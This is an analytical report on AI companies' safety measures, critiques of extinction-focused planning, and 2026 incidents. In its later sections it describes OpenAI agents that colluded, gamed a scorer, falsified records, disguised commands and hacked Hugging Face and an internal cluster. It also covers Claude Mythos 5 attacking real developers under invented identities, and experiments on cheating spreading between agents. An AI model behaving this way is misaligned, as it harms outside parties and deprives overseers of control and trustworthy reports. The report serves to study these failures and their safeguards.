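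Todd agrees with RAND that companies probably can't currently keep out a determined national adversary. He and Karnofsky still think imperfect security is worthwhile, because it means fewer attackers could succeed, and those who could would take longer. Karnofsky suggests that a theft might take months, and that the thieves might also need the software and working methods the company had built around the model. Such a delay matters because a model can be out of date within months.

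Securing models against theft has the fewest opponents of any measure on these lists, since it also protects a company's most valuable property. That is a reason to expect companies to invest in it without much persuasion, though perhaps only enough to protect their profits, which is less than the public would want. Security against theft does not stop a rival from developing the same abilities independently, or a misaligned model from causing harm with the access its developer gave it.

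### Review before internal deployment

Companies normally use a new model internally well before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Apollo Research points out that a model used internally may have weaker safeguards than the public version and much wider access, including permission to change the company's code. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

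A review before internal use is meant to catch a misaligned model before it can work on its successor. In 2025 Stix and Pistillo advised companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment. Before staff began using a model, the company would test it for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and test whether the company's controls could contain a scheming model. A cautious company could then give a small group access to the model, with few permissions for the model itself, and expand both only if nothing went wrong.

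Outsiders can help assess the danger from misaligned agents working inside AI companies. In February and March 2026, METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The hardest practical question is when to do the review. Training produces a series of versions, and staff may find one useful long before training ends, so there is often no obvious first day of use. A later improvement may also make an earlier review worthless. European rules call for a new assessment of the riskiest general-purpose models when their capabilities change materially, but according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the rules let the company decide what counts as a material change. Testing is itself risky because the company has to run the model, so the model needs to be strongly isolated from the start of the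 review.

Internal review also takes time that a company could spend using its new model to speed up research. If a company has the best model in the world to itself for six weeks, each day of review leaves one less day of faster research. This probably explains why companies have been slower to accept internal review than better security, and why the Future of Life Institute's panel still had to press OpenAI for it in July 2026.

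### Shutdown plans and Microsoft's draft code

People need to be able to stop a dangerous model that gets past the other safeguards. Todd recommends agreeing in advance on "red lines", kinds of AI behaviour that would trigger a prepared response, such as telling the government, switching off the model or slowing development generally. He worries that people quickly get used to abilities that would have alarmed them two years earlier, and a written line makes that change harder to ignore. The experts in the 2023 survey also supported companies having and practising emergency plans, with a score of 1.6.

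Practicing a shutdown matters because shutdowns get more disruptive as a company hands more of its work to AI. At Anthropic, stopping every agent would already interrupt much of the research and engineering. Staff who have never tried it may not know which systems would fail, which gives an executive a strong reason to wait for more evidence before ordering one.

The other weakness is that a company can switch off only the computers it controls. Todd says that if an AI system escaped onto the internet, nobody could currently track all the computers it might be using or turn them off quickly. Manufacturers could design chips that make this possible, but a company cannot add that feature to everyone else's machines during an emergency.

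Shutdown is also easier if the model does not resist it. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must accept any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They must not set their own goals, increase their own access, get around restrictions, hide their actions from human auditors, or keep working after their authorisation expires. The code takes priority over instructions from businesses that use the models, and those businesses' policies take priority over instructions from individual users. Neither businesses nor users can override the rules on human control.

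Under Microsoft's draft AI code, a model that cannot finish a task without breaking the code must fail the task, Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports. This is perhaps the most useful rule in the draft, because developers usually train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that gets credit only for finishing may learn to treat a security barrier as another obstacle. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that Microsoft would count any violation as a failure, even if the model completed the task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part and had at times tried to cover their tracks.

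Writing the rule is much easier than training a model to follow it. Microsoft calls its code a "north star" and accepts that models may behave differently in new or ambiguous situations, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. When the company published the draft, it had not used it to train any model. It invited comments for six weeks and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Even after training a model on the code, a company would have to find out whether the model accepted shutdown sincerely or only when it expected a test. Outsiders can still check for definite violations, since a model that works around a restriction has plainly broken the code.

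Microsoft also says it would give up some capability, generality or autonomy to keep its models under human control. This is close to what Aguirre recommends, but Microsoft still hopes to build a form of superintelligence and has not said how much it would give up.

### Protection for staff who raise concerns

Every measure so far relies on people inside the company. An executive can overrule a review that finds a serious problem, and outsiders may never learn about the problem or the decision. Todd therefore wants better legal protection and support for whistleblowers, who can reveal problems that tests and reporting rules miss. The protection can help even if nobody uses it. Karnofsky suggests that a company's test results would be easier to trust if its managers knew that an employee might expose false ones.

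Employees need to be able to raise safety concerns with someone other than their manager, such as the board or a regulator, without losing their jobs. To encourage them to speak up, companies could also promise that no one will ever lose shares for raising a safety concern. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did, and most people with a mortgage would hesitate to do the same.

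Coxon's case also shows how hard it is to write such a protection. He did not allege that Anthropic had broken a law or a specific promise. A rule that protects only reports of illegal acts would not cover him, since building a dangerous model may be legal. A rule that covers every honest worry would require the people receiving the reports to separate new evidence from disagreements about strategy that everyone in the company already knows about. Clear safety commitments make the job easier, because an employee can report that the company has broken one.

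Whistleblowers also have to know that something is wrong. As AI does more of the work, fewer people may see a given experiment or read the code behind it, and an AI agent cannot be relied on to report its own misconduct.

### Whether such lists let companies race

A company could adopt nearly everything described here and still build superintelligence as fast as it can. Critics fear that it would then look responsible without being much safer. A published code and a large safety team help with recruitment and may persuade governments that stricter rules are unnecessary. Companies also tend to most readily accept the measures that slow them down least. In the 2023 survey, avoiding big jumps in capability had the second-lowest support, although company staff supported it slightly more than others did.

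Karnofsky concedes much of this. He expects any realistic standard to be "squishy", so that a company could choose a lenient auditor or follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. He is also uneasy about his own suggestion of a successful, careful AI company. Until AI becomes truly dangerous, the company's leaders can always argue that they must move fast today to have influence later, and outsiders cannot reliably tell whether they will change course. He thought such a company would not have to speed up the race much if it released nothing more advanced than its rivals had. Anthropic, the company that most often makes this argument for itself, was at the front of the field by 2026.

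He replies that weak standards still change behaviour. A company that ignores them risks bad publicity and unhappy staff, so it has more reason to invest in alignment and to make do with less capable models in the meantime. Once a few leading companies sign up, those that refuse start to look odd. The standards also create a profession of testers and auditors, and governments that decide to regulate can hire them and copy their methods.

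Karnofsky's standards have spread much as he hoped. Sixteen companies made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, and California's AI law now requires Anthropic to have a safety framework. But Karnofsky also imagined that a company could abandon a voluntary standard and face no consequence worse than having to admit it. This happened too when the leading companies weakened their promises to pause, which were the most demanding part of the standards.

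Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not claim that technical measures are enough, and they call governance "equally if not more important". Todd likewise lists preparing for a slowdown alongside better security and alignment research.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to companies that treat the list as a substitute for slowing down, and it is a weak reason to leave the measures out. A company that raced without guarding its weights or reviewing its models would be more dangerous than one that raced with those protections. The protections do harm if they make people accept a faster race than they otherwise would. One way to tell whether a measure is a substitute for slowing down is to check whether it has ever delayed anything. OpenAI's alignment tests did so at least once, when they caused the company to miss its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. There had not yet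 been an occasion for Microsoft's code to delay anything.

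## The case against planning around extinction

Some researchers want AI companies to improve security and oversight but do not think the companies should plan around a takeover. The best known are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They expect people to keep control of AI too, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

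### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor describe losing control of AI as a two-step process. First, a system's growing capability would give it power, meaning the ability to change the world. Then the system would use that power against people's interests. Researchers who fear a takeover often doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing the first, by limiting the power that capable systems have.

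In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe their power more to technology than to their biology, which has hardly changed since prehistory. They see AI as another such technology, so they think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. A machine's speed is decisive in chess, but they think it matters that much in few real tasks. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

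The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the related argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow until it amounts to omniscience. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument only requires this trend to continue past the human level. This answers Pinker well, but it doesn't establish that more intelligence would bring power.

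Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. AI faces a similar delay wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let them learn from crashes.

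This delay gives people a chance to catch dangerous systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be controlled mainly where people use it. An organisation can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. They do not want a person to approve every action, because the approver would end up agreeing without checking. They expect businesses to adopt good controls largely out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

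"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 estimated had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Unlike the asteroid, however, AI may become more dangerous while researchers study it, because companies keep building more capable systems.

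### Protecting the targets

Even if people cannot reliably make a model harmless, they can protect what it might attack. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so a model cannot reliably refuse only the fraudster, but a spam filter or a secure browser can still stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. It also offers some protection against misaligned AI, because a hospital's secure computers are harder for any attacker to break into, whether human or AI.

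The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* recommended in May 2026 that governments help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to find their own weaknesses. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. The paper points out that programs have been superhuman at finding certain software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited because anyone could use them. It also calls for governments to collect much better evidence, for instance on how criminals actually use AI.

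By contrast, they oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on releasing model weights. They think such limits would create new dangers by concentrating power in a few companies. If everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw could leave them all vulnerable, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the companies' own researchers would have enough access to do serious safety research. Defenders would also lose tools that attackers could keep by ignoring the rules.

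Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the limits would last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and they think rivals can match the best models within months. Governments would therefore need ever stricter controls. MIRI would answer that advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck, though controlling chips would be a less effective way to limit AI if training needed fewer of them.

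They concede that if they are wrong about superintelligence, promoting competition and openly released models could make it harder to control. They still recommend these policies, but cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. Most of their other proposals would help whether or not they are right.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of the dangers, because AI can develop harmful abilities that its makers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. An AI agent that acts against its developer's wishes would not have to wait either.

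### What they would ask of a company

Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want from companies would also appeal to people who fear a takeover:

| Measure | Their position |
|---|---|
| Restricting and monitoring agents | Strongly in favour |
| Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | In favour |
| Protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers | In favour |
| Tests before release | Acceptable, especially if they give defenders time to prepare |
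| Alignment training | Useful, but not the main defence |
| Removing knowledge from models because someone might misuse it | Generally against |
| Licences to build powerful models, or a ban on releasing weights | Against |

Kapoor and Narayanan value independent evaluation partly because companies describe their own results selectively. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still accepted the result as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods.

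The worldwide halt that MIRI proposes would be an extreme form of the restrictions these critics oppose. A company that took their advice would keep developing more capable models and judge its safety work by how well it controlled its agents and helped defenders.

### How the argument fared in 2026

The Hugging Face attack weakened this argument. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Like the robot that steals paperclips, they pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means, but they did so during testing, before any customer could reject them.

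Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. These concessions matter because their original argument relied heavily on organisations controlling AI out of self-interest. They now want the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, which they describe as a key way to "pace the frontier".

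They still regard the incidents mainly as security failures. They write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that further investment in control is therefore likely to achieve more than the same investment in alignment. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with more capable agents if companies pay for it. They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. That is true of the agents people caught, but an agent that hid its actions well would not have been recorded.

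Slow adoption of AI also offers less protection inside AI companies than elsewhere. Anthropic's models already lead a growing share of its research, so a takeover could begin there even if hospitals and law firms took decades to adopt AI.

Narayanan replied in September 2026 that delegating tasks to AI falls far short of an intelligence explosion. In his view, a company could automate many tasks without automating the whole research process, and could automate the whole process without speeding up progress. If progress did speed up, that alone would not amount to recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify clearly, while people do the work between those tasks.

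In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he cites software as a precedent, since AI now writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. He estimates that writing code was only about a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for it, and those parts have grown as coding has become faster. The precedent is useful, but a software firm's customers insist on having someone to hold responsible, and an AI company improving its own models has no such customer.

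Evidence published in November suggests that progress has sped up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That fits Narayanan's prediction in one respect, since he expects AI to take over clearly specified tasks. Ball adds that some sceptics attribute the speedup to Anthropic's spending on computing, which is growing even faster than its models' abilities. Whatever the cause, faster progress leaves people less time to improve the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

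It need not lead to runaway progress. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. To see what that could mean, suppose that each unit of progress enables AI to add r more units, which enable r² more, and so on. The loop sustains itself if r is 1. If it is five times too weak, r is 0.2, and one unit of progress grows to only

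1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 units.

Naam says he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI. In the same month, thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 is not far below 50%.

Narayanan does think it would be dangerous to have a closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He thinks people can stay in control as long as they take part at enough points in the process, and that a closed loop could end that control. He calls such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power or superintelligence itself. His position is close to that of Amodei, who would also restrict the use of new models to build their successors.

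### Catastrophe without extinction

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but doubts that it would cause human extinction. One reason for doubt is that killing everyone would be physically difficult. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, compares making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. The whole thing fails if the temperature or the order of the steps is wrong. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making the virus, since people already ask AI which experiments to run.

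RAND takes the dangers seriously but sees people playing a larger part in them. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that RAND concluded AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if armed forces give AI a role in the decision. In RAND's scenario for a biological attack, people carry out the attack rather than autonomous AI.

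These doubts weaken one part of the argument for drastic measures, because if many people would survive the worst accident, they could learn from it. But Xing's objection is about how AI would kill everyone, and a system could take permanent control without killing everyone. The Indian Express's *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* concludes that people can reject the prediction of extinction and still keep the precautions, such as making sure a person can actually stop a system.

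### Distraction and marketing

Other critics object to how talk of extinction affects the debate about AI. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* warns that it may drown out more sober discussion. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes that much more mundane losses are far more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as inequality and mass surveillance deserve more attention than a takeover.

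Critics who say that extinction talk distracts people would need to show that it reduces attention to other harms. An experiment could test whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about surveillance or lost jobs. Researchers could also check whether legislators drop bills on present harms when warnings of extinction are in the news. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024, the year after industry leaders signed the statement on extinction. That is some evidence against a large distraction, although there might have been more bills without the statement. Some of the same measures would also address both concerns. The Persuasion article itself recommends that independent experts test and approve the more powerful systems.

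The marketing argument questions the AI industry's motives for warning about extinction. Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the extinction story. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told CityNews that such stories help the leading labs recruit. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks tech leaders present superintelligence as inevitable so that they appear to be the only people who can make it safe. Benthall notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

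Good evidence for this would be internal documents in which executives doubted their own warnings, or warnings that grew louder whenever a company needed money. The timing Benthall describes is suggestive, but he also says these fears are old and helped to motivate many of the companies' founders. Coxon, who gave up Anthropic shares when he resigned, insists that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt". In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says executives tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private.

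A company could also believe its warnings and profit from them. The profit would be a good reason to distrust the remedies it proposes, particularly any that burden its rivals more than itself, but it would not make the danger less real.

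## How likely a takeover is, and what the evidence shows

Whether a company should slow down or stop depends on how likely a takeover is, so much of the disagreement over what companies should do starts with that question. Several well-known researchers gave estimates in September 2026, some of them numerical. By then there was also better evidence than opinion, because AI agents had attacked real organisations that summer during tests of their hacking skills.

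### What the estimates measure

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, International Business Times reports. In the same week, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger replied to him with an estimate of his own. The New Indian Express gives Coxon's estimate. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, also issued a warning, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) does not quote a number from him. The table adds three older or vaguer estimates.

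| Who | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Coxon | AI causes human extinction | Within the next decade | 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| Amodei | Civilisational catastrophe | Not stated | 10–25% |
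| Carlsmith, 2022 | Power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe | By 2070 | Above 10% |
| MIRI's research leaders, 2025 | Human extinction, unless governments intervene soon and aggressively | Not stated | Above 90% |

Only the first three rows describe roughly the same event over the same period. Amodei's range has no deadline and covers a civilisational catastrophe, which could leave most people alive, although International Business Times calls his, Hinton's and Hubinger's figures "different numbers on the same claim". The event Christiano estimates is also broader than extinction, since people could permanently lose control and survive.

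None of the first three is an estimate of takeover itself. AI systems killing everyone on their own initiative would be a takeover, so someone who gives that a 10% chance should give takeover at least a 10% chance over the same period. How much higher their estimate should be depends on how likely they think people are to survive a takeover.

Hubinger considers present chatbots a low extinction risk. What worries him is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, so his figure combines a forecast of what companies will build with a judgement of what it would do. Two people could reach 10% in very different ways:

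50% chance that someone builds it × 20% chance that it then kills everyone = 10%

10% chance that someone builds it × 100% chance that it then kills everyone = 10%

Two people who both put the chance of an AI takeover at 20% can still disagree about what would lower it, and that disagreement matters more to a company than any other the shared estimate leaves out. One has good reason to fund alignment research, since it could reduce the risk, while the other thinks the only thing that would help is not building the AI.

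The agreement on 10% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because these people chose to speak publicly and are not a representative sample of the field, and Hubinger was replying directly to Coxon. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, gives no such figure. According to The New Indian Express, it describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous", and finds that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

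### Whether a guess is better than nothing

In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor objected that such numbers are not based on any special knowledge. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, calls them gut feelings. Hinton agrees on this point and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI takeover precisely. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of millions of crashes, but there are no records of takeovers. Knowing how to build a model also doesn't mean knowing how to forecast its effects on the world. Insiders do know some relevant things, such as how far alignment research has got, but there is no agreed method for turning that knowledge into a percentage.

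The usual reply is that companies still need some estimate to make decisions. A company that trains its next model is treating the risk as low enough to accept, even if nobody writes down a number. Hinton takes roughly this view, saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that people should be cautious anyway.

How good the estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard would halve the risk of extinction. If the risk is 10%, the safeguard removes five percentage points. If it is only 0.1%, the safeguard removes 0.05 points, which in a world of eight billion people is still equivalent to

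8,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = 4 million deaths avoided on average.

Monitoring agents more closely is worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. But a halt lasting decades could delay cures that would save a great many lives, so whether it is justified might depend on which figure is right. The objection is therefore strongest against the advice that requires the greatest sacrifices. It also applies to anyone who is sure that the risk is negligible, since that confidence requires special knowledge too.

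### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest evidence about how advanced agents misbehave comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it worked on with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

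OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. The agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another, but they could all install software from the same internal library.

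ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the software library, where other agents could read it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

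The agents took under four hours to develop a way of working out the flag for any task without solving it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators. But some agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so nothing they did afterwards improved their scores.

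They spent the following days trying to fool this imaginary check. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they were supposed to hack, and others worked on falsifying the records of what they had done. Several agreed to ruin their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked.

Agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there that would reveal more about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown security flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of those already established on the message board.

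The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's staff discovered them that day through a security alert, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. An OpenAI team had seen agents leaving one another messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know about it.

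The harm was small. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

### What the agents were after

METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. It classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one motive. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in credentials and shared systems more broadly. Twenty-one showed a wish to help the other agents.

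The agents usually recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real dataset owner, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. No agent alerted a person, and at most six considered doing so.

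In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. The agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. The technique would also work on people, because it falsified the transcripts METR was reading.

As far as the evidence shows, the agents were trying to pass a test. Nothing in it suggests that they were after lasting power over anyone, but it does support Carlsmith's claim that resources are useful for almost any goal. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because the group might need them.

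OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, complicated forms of cheating became more common, and the training then rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues had warned of this kind of flawed reward.

METR's evidence for what the agents did is stronger than its evidence for what they didn't do. Anyone with access can check that an agent wrote a particular message, but METR's finding of no plot against humans depends on how thorough the search was. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled them. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose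 in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the wrong target

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out, something similar happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI ran seven models on hacking exercises between 25 and 28 July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

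In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for keywords from its exercise and mistook two real software developers for its targets. It then submitted malicious code to a public software project and pressed a developer to accept it, using identities it had invented. AISI's monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all related tests. AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

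AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents set up this way attacked real targets. The setup explains why nothing stopped Mythos 5, but not why the model lied to a stranger.

One innocent explanation is that the model thought the situation was fictional. AISI at first could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. AISI later replayed the scenario in a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published on 23 October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the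 model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Ignorance alone therefore does not seem to explain the attacks, although a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

Anthropic gave a similar diagnosis of incidents in which its own models broke into outside organisations during tests. It said Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Meta reported a comparable case in August. Several companies' models have behaved this way, so it is hard to blame one company's training.

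### Cheating that spreads between agents

The Hugging Face agents often joined in because others already had. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how strong this effect is in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. That total counts an agent again in each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

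Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it as faulty, or they could cheat by deliberately making their program return the wrong answer.

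When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

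Agents often cheated even after a teammate's cheat was rejected. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them went on to cheat. This suggests that a teammate's cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a working method, and that rejecting it removes only the permission.

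Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

But agents did not always keep cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of their agents cheated. Early warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of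 agents cheated despite a warning.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which shows that copying cheats is not inevitable. These results can't be used to rank companies, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

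The experiments involved a mild offence, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would join in something much worse. The main lesson for companies is that a model that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group, so testing one agent at a time is not enough.

### From cheating to takeover

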